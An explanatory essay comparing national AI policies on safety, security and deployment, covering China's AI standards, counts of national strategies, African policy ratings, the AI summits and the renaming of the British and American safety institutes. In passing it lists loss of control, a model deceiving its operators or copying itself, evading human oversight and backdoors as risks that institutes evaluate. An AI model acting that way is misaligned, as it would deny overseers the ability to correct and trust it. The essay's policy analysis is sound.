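# National AI policy on safety, security and deployment, and how China's compares

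## What do safety, security and deployment mean in AI policy?

AI policy covers the strategies, laws, institutes and spending a government uses to shape how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. A common account holds that most governments put safety and security first because they worry about what the technology might do, while China puts deployment first because it wants AI used in its factories, hospitals and offices as soon as possible.

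Writers who agree about China's side of this contrast often disagree about the other side. Just Security, an American online journal of law and policy, describes Chinese policy as an "adoption-first strategy". Wu (2025), in *From innovation to deployment*, takes the same view of China, but contrasts it with a United States that stresses innovation and dominance in semiconductors, and a European Union that stresses its values. Safety hardly features in that comparison. Testing the contrast requires defining its terms first.

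### Three aims, and a policy for each

AI safety means preventing AI systems from causing harm, whether through error, misuse, or a system acting against its operators' intentions. A required model test is a clear example of a safety policy. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, includes one for services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. Testers sample the model's output, and at least 90 percent of the sample must be free of all 31 types of risk the standard lists.

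AI security means protecting a state, its people and its systems from hostile or criminal use of AI, and protecting AI systems from attack. Export limits on chips are a security measure because they are meant to keep computing power from a rival who might use it for hostile ends, though they don't make any model behave better. For example, the Trump administration cited risks to national security when it restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, according to Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership*.

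Deployment means using existing AI systems in firms, public services and products, and diffusion is the spread of deployment across an economy. A simple deployment policy is a grant that helps a factory pay for cameras and software to spot faulty parts. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes a Chinese initiative, "AI + Manufacturing", that is meant to promote this kind of industrial upgrading.

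*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned review by more than 100 experts, also distinguishes deployment from adoption. Deployment makes a system available for real use, while adoption happens when people or organisations start to use it. Policy writing tends to conflate the two, which matters for the figures because a ministry can count every system that factories have installed without knowing how many workers use one.

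The border between safety and security is harder to fix because definitions differ on where misuse belongs. Bengio and colleagues call a system safe when it is unlikely to cause harm through malfunction or malicious misuse, and they reserve "security" for its resistance to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of its code. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, find this definition of safety too broad. They would use "safety" for accidental harm and "security" for deliberate attacks, because the two call for different tools. For example, a checksum, a short number that anyone can compute from a message, can reveal accidental corruption in transit. But an attacker can alter the message and compute a new checksum, so protecting against attacks takes a code that depends on a secret key. On their definitions, a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice has a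 safety problem, and one that an attacker tricks into writing malicious code has a security problem.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) offers another test, which measures safety against the level of risk a society will tolerate across the whole system, including its users, and security against a policy that the system's owner writes. By this test, much of what laws and company frameworks call safety is security, because it enforces limits that developers set for themselves.

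Each of these definitions suits the purpose it was written for. But a strict division by intent is awkward for comparing governments, because much of what they call "AI safety" would then count as security. It is more practical to classify a measure by what it acts on. A test or filter that changes how a system behaves counts as safety, even if it guards against a criminal. A measure that acts against the attacker, or protects a model from theft or tampering, counts as security.

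### When one measure serves two aims

Even with that rule, many measures count as both safety and security. For example, if a government makes developers check whether a new model will help a user write malware, the check makes the model less likely to do harm and also denies criminals a tool. In the Chinese standard, the chapter on model safety contains both the 90 percent test and an instruction for providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors, hidden weaknesses that let someone manipulate a system later. Lin and colleagues give the example of a hacker hijacking and crashing a self-driving car, where the security failure causes the safety failure.

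Safety measures can also serve deployment. A hospital is more likely to buy a diagnostic system that has passed a demanding test than one that has passed none. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, makes this argument in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, where he expects that a shared understanding of AI's capabilities will "build trust, enable adoption". Strict testing alone therefore doesn't show whether a government cares about safety for its own sake or mainly wants nervous customers to buy.

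The aims can also conflict. Lin and colleagues note that revealing a model's inner workings helps inspectors find faults but may show attackers where the model is weak.

### Anquan

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* points out that Chinese discussions of AI use it in both senses. German *Sicherheit* is much the same. Every translator of a Chinese AI policy has to choose between the two English words, often several times on a page.

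The national standard with the 90 percent test shows why the choice between "safety" and "security" matters. Its Chinese title uses *anquan* twice. Translators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the first as "cybersecurity" and the second as "safety", producing "Basic Safety Requirements". The Chinese drafters' own English title uses "Basic security requirements". The translators explain in a footnote that they chose "safety" because the drafters are mostly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems, and much less with deliberate abuse or sabotage. That is a reasonable reading of the text, but a researcher who counts Chinese "safety" documents by their English titles will include or miss this one depending on which version they find.

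Other translators have done the opposite. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) calls a Chinese think tank's paper an "AI Security White Paper" and uses the phrase "security issues" in a passage that starts from Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Most English-speaking specialists would call robots disobeying humans a safety issue.

Word order can mislead too. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, study the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its English name puts safety first, but its Chinese name puts development before *anquan*.

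Even a perfect translation would not show which harms the drafters had in mind. An English reader probably expects a "safety test" to include questions about suicide or explosives, and some of the standard's listed risks do match international practice. But according to the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), violations of the Communist Party's "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, top the list. The China Media Project raises this point against Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who saw a "strong similarity" between Chinese and foreign thinking on catastrophic risk in a pledge that Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024. The two readings are compatible, since a company can promise to guard against catastrophe and also be legally required to filter political content. The meaning of *anquan* in a given clause depends on the harm the clause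 names and whether it assumes an attacker.

### Frontier models, open weights, AGI and loss of control

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model can drop out of the category without changing if more capable ones are released. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) accordingly defines frontier AI by capability and sets no threshold for model size or training computation. Its definition is wider than most because it includes leading specialised models and the robots and software agents that run on them.

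An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters are public, so anyone can download, run and modify it. The parameters are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Once copies are in circulation, the developer has no practical way to recall them.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Definitions vary, so two officials who both promise to reach AGI first may mean quite different things. Brookings requires human-level performance on most cognitive tasks, while Bengio and colleagues require it on all or almost all of them. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, require the ability to outthink the smartest humans.

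Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues also describe a passive form, in which a society relies on AI for so many decisions that people gradually lose control. Deployment policy bears directly on the passive form, which can occur without any AI system resisting control if many ordinary systems are in use and people have stopped checking them.

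### Three races

Kahl and Mitre count at least five AI races between the United States and China, including one to bring AI into national security organisations, though politicians and journalists speak of a single "AI race". Three others matter most for comparing China with other countries, and people often present evidence about one as evidence about another.

One is the race to build the most capable model, in which many American companies are aiming for AGI. The race can be seen in test scores, computing power and capital. According to Brookings, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026.

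The race to spread AI through the economy has different measures, such as the share of firms that use AI and how much they benefit from it. In Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*, Gong Ke, of the Chinese Institute of New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Strategies, distinguished between the two races. He said that the text of AI Plus, the Chinese government's 2025 programme for spreading AI, mentions neither AGI nor chips, but that Beijing understands the importance of both and has chosen to emphasise diffusion more. Their omission from this one document is therefore weak evidence about the government's overall ambitions.

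There is also a contest to sell AI abroad, or to give it away there and earn money later. Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights and charge for integration and support. Brookings reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in cumulative downloads on platforms such as Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It also reports that Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. These successes in foreign markets don't show whether businesses within China, such as a furniture maker in Guangdong, use AI.

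*Who Is Winning the AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, concludes that the United States leads on capability and capital, China on cost and industrial capacity, and Ukraine on adoption in battle. Governments also compete in more than one area at a time. According to Just Security's summary, the American AI Action Plan of July 2025 aims at innovation, adoption and the promotion of American technology abroad. So a Chinese plan full of deployment targets does not by itself show that China differs from other countries; their plans have to be checked too.

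### Four places to look for a government's emphasis

A national AI strategy sets aims for the whole country and usually has no legal force. Researchers compare strategies by coding them, which means marking which elements from a fixed list occur in each text. The list in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) includes becoming an AI leader, ensuring national security, AI in the public sector and AI education. Coding lets researchers compare dozens of countries, but some elements record only that a strategy mentions a topic, such as responsible AI development, and a government can mention a topic without committing to act on it.

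Laws place a greater burden on companies, which have to obey them. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to make them legal duties. Rules also have to be enforced, and the Georgetown translators doubt that China can enforce the stricter parts of its standard, given how fiercely its AI companies compete.

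A country's institutions are evidence of whether anyone is carrying out its AI policy. An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The term also covers institutes that have been renamed, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association presents itself as China's counterpart to these institutes, but Singer and colleagues found in 2025 that it mainly represented the country abroad and did not test models itself, though several of its member organisations did.

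The World Internet Conference looked for this kind of gap in 24 countries, using 22 indicators. About two-thirds of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards. Only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents, and about a fifth for controlling risks when a system goes into use. The writing group came from Beijing institutions. It relied on public information, so it may have missed work that governments keep secret. The pattern is still unsurprising, because writing a standard costs less than staffing a laboratory.

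Spending is the remaining sign of a government's priorities, and the easiest to misread, because most of the large figures in circulation are for private investment and reflect what investors want. Private investment in generative AI, for example, came to $33.9 billion in 2024, which Bengio and colleagues compare with the much smaller known sums for helping societies withstand AI's harms. A government's own priorities show in its grants, purchases, loans and tax breaks, which are often scattered over several ministries and levels of government.

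A researcher can reach a different answer from each of the four places. Suppose one ranks an invented country, Lorvania, against nine others by the weight it gives to safety. Lorvania comes first on strategy, because its strategy devotes 30 of its 50 pages to safe AI, more than any other country's. It comes eighth on law, because its parliament has banned hacking with AI but has never required developers to test a model. Its safety institute, which employs 80 people to test models whenever the developers agree to it, ranks third. Lorvania comes last on budget, because the institute receives 20 million a year while factories that install AI receive 2 billion. A reader could therefore conclude that Lorvania puts safety first or that it puts deployment first, depending on whether they had read the strategy or the budget.

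## Do most national AI policies put safety and security first?

Of these four places, strategies are the easiest to compare across countries, and most of them do not put national security first. It is harder to establish whether they put safety first, because the largest study did not count safety separately. Most governments aim to support research, build skills and compete.

### What 74 strategies contain

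The largest comparison is *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, which Benjamin Faveri and Brie Bhasin published in August 2026. They searched 205 countries, including some outside the United Nations, for documents that dealt only with AI and covered the whole country. This excluded digital strategies with a chapter on AI and plans for a single sector such as the armed forces. By the end of 2025, 95 countries had published a strategy and 30 more were writing one. Faveri and Bhasin dropped strategies they could not obtain or that were not in English, and counted updated strategies separately. This left 74 national strategies, plus regional ones from the European Union, the African Union and the Nordic and Baltic countries.

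The researchers compiled their list of elements while reading the strategies, and sorted it into goals (what a government wants to achieve), approaches (how it plans to achieve it) and principles (the values it promises to respect). Each group has broad codes that contain narrower ones. For example, "Support National AI Research" is a broad approach, and training more specialists and graduate students is a narrower code within it. A strategy scored 1 on an element only if a passage in its text supported that score, and 0 otherwise. Spain's 2024 strategy scored 1 on the training code because it mentions new university courses and training grants.

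| Element | Type | Strategies (of 74) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support national AI research | Approach | 71 | 96% |
| Ethical AI use | Principle | 68 | 92% |
| Build capacity | Goal | 61 | 82% |
| Become an AI leader | Goal | 59 | 80% |
| Human rights | Goal | 23 | 31% |
| National security | Goal | 15 | 20% |

Fewer than 30 of the strategies propose to focus on laws and regulation.

A strategy that doesn't name national security as a goal can't be putting it first, so at most 15 of the 74 strategies do. The real number is probably lower, since a strategy can name national security as one goal among several.

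The 92 percent for ethical use is weak evidence that nearly every government puts safety near the top, because only one of the ten narrower codes under ethical use mentions safety. The ten include privacy, transparency, human dignity and inclusion, so a government could score a 1 for ethical use by promising to protect personal data.

### What the count leaves out

Faveri and Bhasin's codebook has no broad code for safety. Safety appears in three narrower codes: "Ensure Safety and Security", "Safe and Responsible AI" and "Addresses Safety and Ethical Risks". Their written results discuss none of the three. Each code combines safety with something else, so even a full tally would not show how many governments want to stop AI systems from causing harm. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that future researchers add AI safety frameworks to the list.

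Many of the documents are also old. Governments published 51 of the 74 in 2022 or earlier, including 18 in 2019, and ChatGPT didn't come out until November 2022. None of the 74 is from 2026. Faveri and Bhasin note that second-generation plans give more weight to safety frameworks, computing power, data and talent, so a count limited to strategies now in force might find more about safety.

Governments have also recently become more interested in AI sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the computing power, data, models and skills it depends on. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes sovereignty as an emerging central principle of national AI policy. Europe and Central Asia had 3 public or part-public AI supercomputers in 2018 and 44 in 2025. Governments that pay for these machines want protection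 against foreign export controls and disputes with suppliers, which is a security aim. They also want their own researchers and companies to have somewhere to train models. Faveri and Bhasin's codebook has a code for infrastructure but none for sovereignty, so it doesn't separate these motives.

Governments may also set security goals in other documents. Faveri and Bhasin cite Canada's 2026 *Defence Industrial Strategy*, which discusses AI throughout but isn't an AI strategy by their definition. The figure of 15 is therefore a fair measure of how often AI strategies set security goals, but it doesn't reliably show how much governments worry about security.

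The language rule affected some regions more than others. Faveri and Bhasin say they excluded 11 strategies for not being in English, though their appendix marks 20 countries' strategies as in another language. Six of the 20 are Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, including Argentina, Chile and Colombia.

China is almost certainly among the 74 and so included in the totals, because the appendix lists it with the countries whose strategies were accessible and gives no foreign language for it. Removing one Chinese document would hardly change the totals. For example, the share with a national security goal would be 19 or 21 percent instead of 20.

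### Why a smaller study found more security

*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) lists national security among the objectives of 45 percent of strategies, more than twice the share Faveri and Bhasin found. The paper gives its sample size only as "15-20" strategies. Its table of countries has 20 rows, and every percentage it reports for an objective is a multiple of five, so 45 percent probably means nine of 20 countries.

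The choice of countries explains much of the gap. The 20 countries include the United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea and ten European countries, but none from Africa and only Brazil from Latin America. Azin and Zandhessami found national security most prominent in strategies from the United States, China and "aligned nations". Countries with large armies or powerful rivals have more reason to think about military uses of AI than Jamaica or Malta. Faveri and Bhasin's appendix lists all 20 countries as having an accessible strategy and marks none of those strategies as foreign-language. If the two teams had coded strategies the same way, nine of the 15 with a national security goal could have come from these 20 countries, and the goal would be rare elsewhere.

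Azin and Zandhessami's method may have added to the difference. They collected action plans and budget documents along with each strategy, so they had more text that could mention a security aim. They also started with a list of objectives from earlier research that already included national security, while Faveri and Bhasin drew their coding categories from the strategies themselves.

The two studies agree on which objectives come first. In the smaller sample, 95 percent of strategies included economic competitiveness and 90 percent included scientific leadership. Azin and Zandhessami also scored how thoroughly each strategy developed its objectives, based on the space, detailed plans and funding it gave them. This comes closer to measuring priority than counting mentions does. Economic competitiveness and scientific leadership scored highest. Ethical or responsible AI appeared in 85 percent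 of strategies, but many developed it only thinly.

### Africa

Faveri and Bhasin could not obtain the strategies of Ghana or Senegal, and Côte d'Ivoire's is in French. Iluobe and Selvan (2026) covered all three countries in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*. They assessed the strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen African countries and the African Union, and read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from 2023 to 2026. They also rated how much emphasis each government gave to development and to safety, so their results are more direct evidence of which comes first.

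The emphasis on development was high in all fourteen strategies. Nigeria, for example, ties AI to its ambition of becoming a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub. Safety varied much more:

| Emphasis on safety | Strategies |
|---|---|
| High | Nigeria, Morocco |
| Medium-high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, African Union |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin, Mauritania |

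No strategy ranked safety above development, and only Nigeria's and Morocco's ranked the two equally. Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire, which were missing from the larger study, both rated low on safety, so that study does not appear to have missed a group of governments that prioritize it.

Speeches contained somewhat less about safety than the strategies did. Nine countries and the African Union appear in both sets. The safety rating was lower in speeches for four of them, unchanged for five and higher for South Africa. Ethiopia's rating fell furthest, from medium-high to low. Morocco is the exception to the overall pattern because its public statements rated high on safety and only medium on development.

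When African governments do discuss safety, they mostly mean disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and lost jobs. During Kenya's 2022 elections, for example, altered audio clips and social media bots helped to inflame ethnic tensions. Iluobe and Selvan found little discussion of what they call structural risks, such as a few companies or states gaining too much power through AI, or advanced systems pursuing goals that conflict with human welfare. They suggest that disinformation and privacy breaches get more attention because they have identifiable victims and fit the work of existing regulators, and because deepfakes often hurt politicians directly.

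One explanation for the emphasis on development is that poorer governments turn to AI safety only after they have dealt with hospitals, schools and electricity. Iluobe and Selvan accept part of this, but reply that many of the harms are already present and that technology companies help to decide which issues governments treat as urgent. Their ratings also give reason to doubt the explanation, because Ethiopia and Rwanda are much poorer than Egypt, yet their strategies rated medium-high on safety and Egypt's rated low. Poverty may still explain why so few governments in the sample address the more distant risks.

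Two researchers judged these ratings from a small set of documents, and they report no check on whether other readers would have given the same scores. The sample also leaves out the many African countries without a strategy, where Iluobe and Selvan think the neglect of safety is probably worse.

### Do laws lean further towards safety?

There is good reason to expect most national AI policies to put safety and security first, because a government usually needs a law to forbid something or to impose a duty on a company. It can fund research or train teachers without a law about AI.

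The best-known count of AI laws doesn't show whether most national policies put safety and security first, because it records the number of laws and not their purpose. Stanford HAI counted the AI-related laws that G20 countries passed between 2016 and 2025. The United States passed 25, South Korea 17, France and Japan 10 each, Italy 9 and China 1. Stanford HAI warns that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones. China's figure also depends on the definition of a law, because Chinese regulators issue many binding AI rules without a vote in the legislature, including the labelling rules for AI-generated content that they completed in March 2025.

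The World Internet Conference's index counts binding rules from government departments together with laws. It puts promotion acts, which support AI without imposing legal obligations, under a separate indicator. The distinction matters because promotion acts are AI laws that do little for safety. Stanford HAI describes four recent national laws, and only one, an American act against intimate deepfakes and similar images, is purely protective. Japan's law promotes AI research and use, while South Korea's and Italy's combine support for AI with safeguards.

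Larger collections of documents show which risks lawmakers write about. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown centre that translated China's standard, keeps AGORA, an archive of laws, bills, standards and other documents about AI. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then used the chosen model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to rate how fully more than 950 documents covered each of 24 kinds of risk. According to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), which uses the same ratings, a document has good coverage of a risk only if it refers to that risk clearly and specifically, in several sentences.

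The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which catalogues AI risks, found that security weaknesses in AI systems were among the risks that most documents covered. Unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency also ranked near the top for coverage, while concentration of power, environmental harm and risks from several AI systems interacting ranked near the bottom. "Governance failure" ranked high too, but the initiative warned in an earlier version of its map that the language model interpreted that category too poorly for the result to be reliable.

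Like African ministers, American lawmakers write mostly about faults and abuses they can already see, and much less about who will hold power if AI becomes far more capable.

However, AGORA is weak evidence about policy worldwide. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* cautions that the collection is mostly American documents in English, most of them federal, and that many are only proposals. A member of Congress can easily introduce a bill on AI safety, and most bills never become law. All 24 categories are also risks, so a bill that offers tax breaks for data centres would score low on every one, and the results would not show that its sponsor cared more about growth.

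Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) came closer to a direct comparison in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*. They classified 883 AGORA documents from American federal, state and local governments by main aim: competition policy, industrial policy, national security, civil and human rights, or "safety and security". They used two commercial language models and their own scoring system, which measures how close a text is in meaning to a written description of each aim. The three methods gave broadly similar totals for competition, industrial policy and civil rights, but differed in which documents they placed under safety and which under national security.

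The difficulty in separating safety from national security comes more from the documents than from the software. The 20 policies that Carvão and colleagues had earlier picked as model examples of "safety and security" averaged 53.3 for safety and security and 54.7 for national security, on a scale from 0 to 100. Both descriptions include cybersecurity, so a rule against hacking can fit either. The researchers mention a proposed US Commerce Department rule that defines a "malicious cyber actor" as a foreign jurisdiction or a foreign person. An engineer might classify that rule as protection for computer systems, while a diplomat might see it as protection against other states. Any claim that American policy puts safety ahead of security, or the reverse, therefore depends heavily on who classifies the policies.

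Outside the United States and China, the best evidence concerns general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined 19 countries and the European Union in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. None of these jurisdictions hosts a developer of the most capable models. They searched laws, guidance, strategies and proposals for provisions on assessing severe risks, testing models, prohibiting some uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

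Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, which suggests that most of these governments take safety seriously enough to address it in policy. But only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the European Union legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Prohibitions covered how a system is used nearly four times as often as what it is capable of, so a regulator generally has to wait for misuse before acting.

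Schwab and colleagues looked only for measures against risk, so their figures can't show whether those measures outnumber the ones that promote AI. They observe that much AI policy in these places aims to secure computing power, skills and industry, and that many governments find this more pressing than reducing risk. The policy database of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has profiles of 89 states but doesn't answer the question either. Schwab and colleagues point out that such inventories often list policies and their status without recording who has to do what.

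Laws probably focus more on preventing harm than strategies do. The evidence is mostly American, and part of the difference reflects what laws are for. No one appears to have counted how many binding AI provisions worldwide protect people and how many promote the industry.

### What "most" can mean

Only 95 of 205 countries (46 percent) had published a national AI strategy by the end of 2025, so the claim that most put safety and security first in such a strategy is false if "most" refers to countries.

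Counts of published national AI strategies show that most aim to support research, build national capacity and make the country a leader in AI, and most promise that AI will be used ethically. Most do not put national security first. Nobody has counted how many put safety first, but the African ratings and the thin treatment of ethics in richer countries' strategies both suggest that few do. Most governments with an AI policy probably do address safety somewhere in it.

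A majority of countries can account for only a small share of AI development. These counts give Malta the same weight as the United States, although companies in the United States and China build most of the world's most capable models.

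## Why did governments take up AI safety and then turn towards security?

Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute in the same week of November 2023. By June 2025, both governments had dropped "safety" from their institutes' names.

The release of ChatGPT had a lot to do with the founding of Britain's AI Safety Institute. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, called it "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in the foreword to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The paper argued that developers could build powerful systems faster than anyone could make them safe. Most tests of the best models took place inside the companies that made them, and no government could verify the results. Developers also warned of the danger. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a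 one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, published by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit.

### Four summits

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The agreed text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), names deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as two sources of danger in frontier models. It singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology as the areas of most concern, so security was on the agenda from the start. The governments resolved to identify shared risks, build evidence about them, develop their own policies and meet again in 2024, but none promised to test a model or stop a release.

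A smaller group discussed testing on the second day. *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. China had joined the declaration but was not in this group.

The governments' most specific text came from Seoul in May 2024. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three agreements. In them, leaders of ten countries and the EU backed a network of safety institutes. Ministers from a wider group then said that a model could be severely dangerous if it could evade human oversight or help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons. They planned to work out with companies the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France.

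Companies promised more than governments did. In AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), 16 developers voluntarily agreed to publish safety frameworks before the French summit and to set their own limits on risk. In the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits. The 16 included the Chinese company Zhipu.

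At the Seoul summit, ministers also began to dilute the focus on safety. They listed innovation and inclusivity beside it, and said they would support the use of AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance. This was eight months before Donald Trump returned to the White House, so the change of American president can't be the whole reason the summits moved away from safety.

The French hosts called their February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. Krishnamurthy's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reports that the meeting sidelined AI's risks and gave attention to AI's energy use. India, China and dozens of other countries supported the summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but Britain and the United States refused to sign it. A British government spokesperson said the text did too little to address national security, while the United States had a different objection.

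JD Vance, the US vice president, made that complaint in a speech on 11 February. He said he had come to discuss opportunity, not safety, and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety" (transcript in The Spectator, *Read*). He mainly attacked what he called "excessive regulation" (Los Angeles Times, *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, 2025), but added that this did not mean all concerns about safety "go out the window" (The Daily Signal, *Vance Outlines Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, 2025). He was much more supportive of security. He accused hostile states of using AI for surveillance, censorship and propaganda, and promised to block them (transcript in Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*).

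India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026 and turned it towards economic growth and social inclusion, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) put the summit's economic boost at $200 billion. In the declaration, which the Embassy of India in Belgrade published as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), governments mostly "take note" of voluntary projects, such as a charter on access to AI resources and a collection of successful uses for others to copy. In a section headed "Secure and Trusted AI", they recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", but the word "safety" does not appear anywhere in the declaration.

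| Summit | Endorsed the main text | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |

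The text with the least about safety attracted the most support, probably because it required so little. It was also the first since Bletchley that the United States, Britain and China all endorsed.

### How Britain's institute changed

Britain's AI Safety Institute grew out of a government taskforce. Its job was to test new frontier models before and after release, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. It had no power over companies. Under its founding paper, it would not regulate, declare any system "safe" or decide whether a company could release a model.

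That paper gave the institute four things to evaluate:

- abilities that could help criminals or terrorists, such as skill in hacking or biology
- effects on society, including bias, discrimination, manipulation, privacy and harm to democracy
- how well a system's safeguards hold up against attack
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself

The paper also said that "both AI safety and security are in scope".

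On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech, Peter Kyle, Donelan's successor, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at a security conference in Munich. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team, run jointly with the Home Office, would study criminal misuse, including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory on the risks of frontier models.

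Kyle (2025) explained the change ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He said work on bias would stay with the department, which already funded a competition for ways to reduce it. The institute would take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He also raised loss of control, warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

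Kyle had said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change", although he also dropped bias and free speech as subjects and added a team. The work changed less than the new name suggests. The AI Security Institute kept studying other effects on society, and has since published large experiments in the journal *Science* on how chatbots persuade people.

The government also used the occasion to promote deployment. The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its model Claude in public services. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", then said that none of the hoped-for growth was possible without mitigating AI's risks. The founding paper made much the same case in 2023, predicting that safer AI would lead to wider adoption.

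### How the American institute changed

The US AI Safety Institute sat within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It defined the risks of AI systems and offered guidance on reducing them, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

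The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gives CAISI six tasks. Some continue the old work, such as making voluntary agreements with developers and testing models for abilities that threaten national security. CAISI would stay inside NIST and concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

Three of the six tasks concern rivals or foreign governments. CAISI would compare American AI with that of "adversaries" and track the state of international competition. It would look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. CAISI, which began by measuring what might go wrong with AI, would also take on a role in trade policy by guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and working for American dominance of international AI standards.

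The list does not include loss of control, and the statement mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only as something that might turn up in an adversary's AI. The phrase "such as" leaves room for other risks, but the word "demonstrable" makes it harder to include dangers that have not yet been demonstrated. The two governments differed on this point, since Kyle had asked his institute to prepare for future risks as well as current ones.

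Lutnick also said that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security", and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". But the old institute could not limit anyone, because companies shared information with it voluntarily. *Safety Secure Innovation* (Carvao, 2025) notes a tension between Lutnick's promise that AI would meet national security standards and his promise that standards would not hold innovators back.

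### Was it a retreat?

The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), from the American research group AI Now Institute, took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the British government had become interested in frontier AI for defence and national security. The statement argued that the systems' weaknesses to cyberattack would put the country at risk if they were used this way. This goes further than the government's announcement. Kyle described the partnership as a way to assess what advanced models can do in fields with both civilian and military uses, and testing a model for dangerous abilities is different from buying it. The worry is still fair, because an institute that works closely with defence agencies may find it harder to criticise systems they want to use.

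Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities, not semantics*, argued against the American change, which he saw as a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". The new task list supports his claim about competitiveness.

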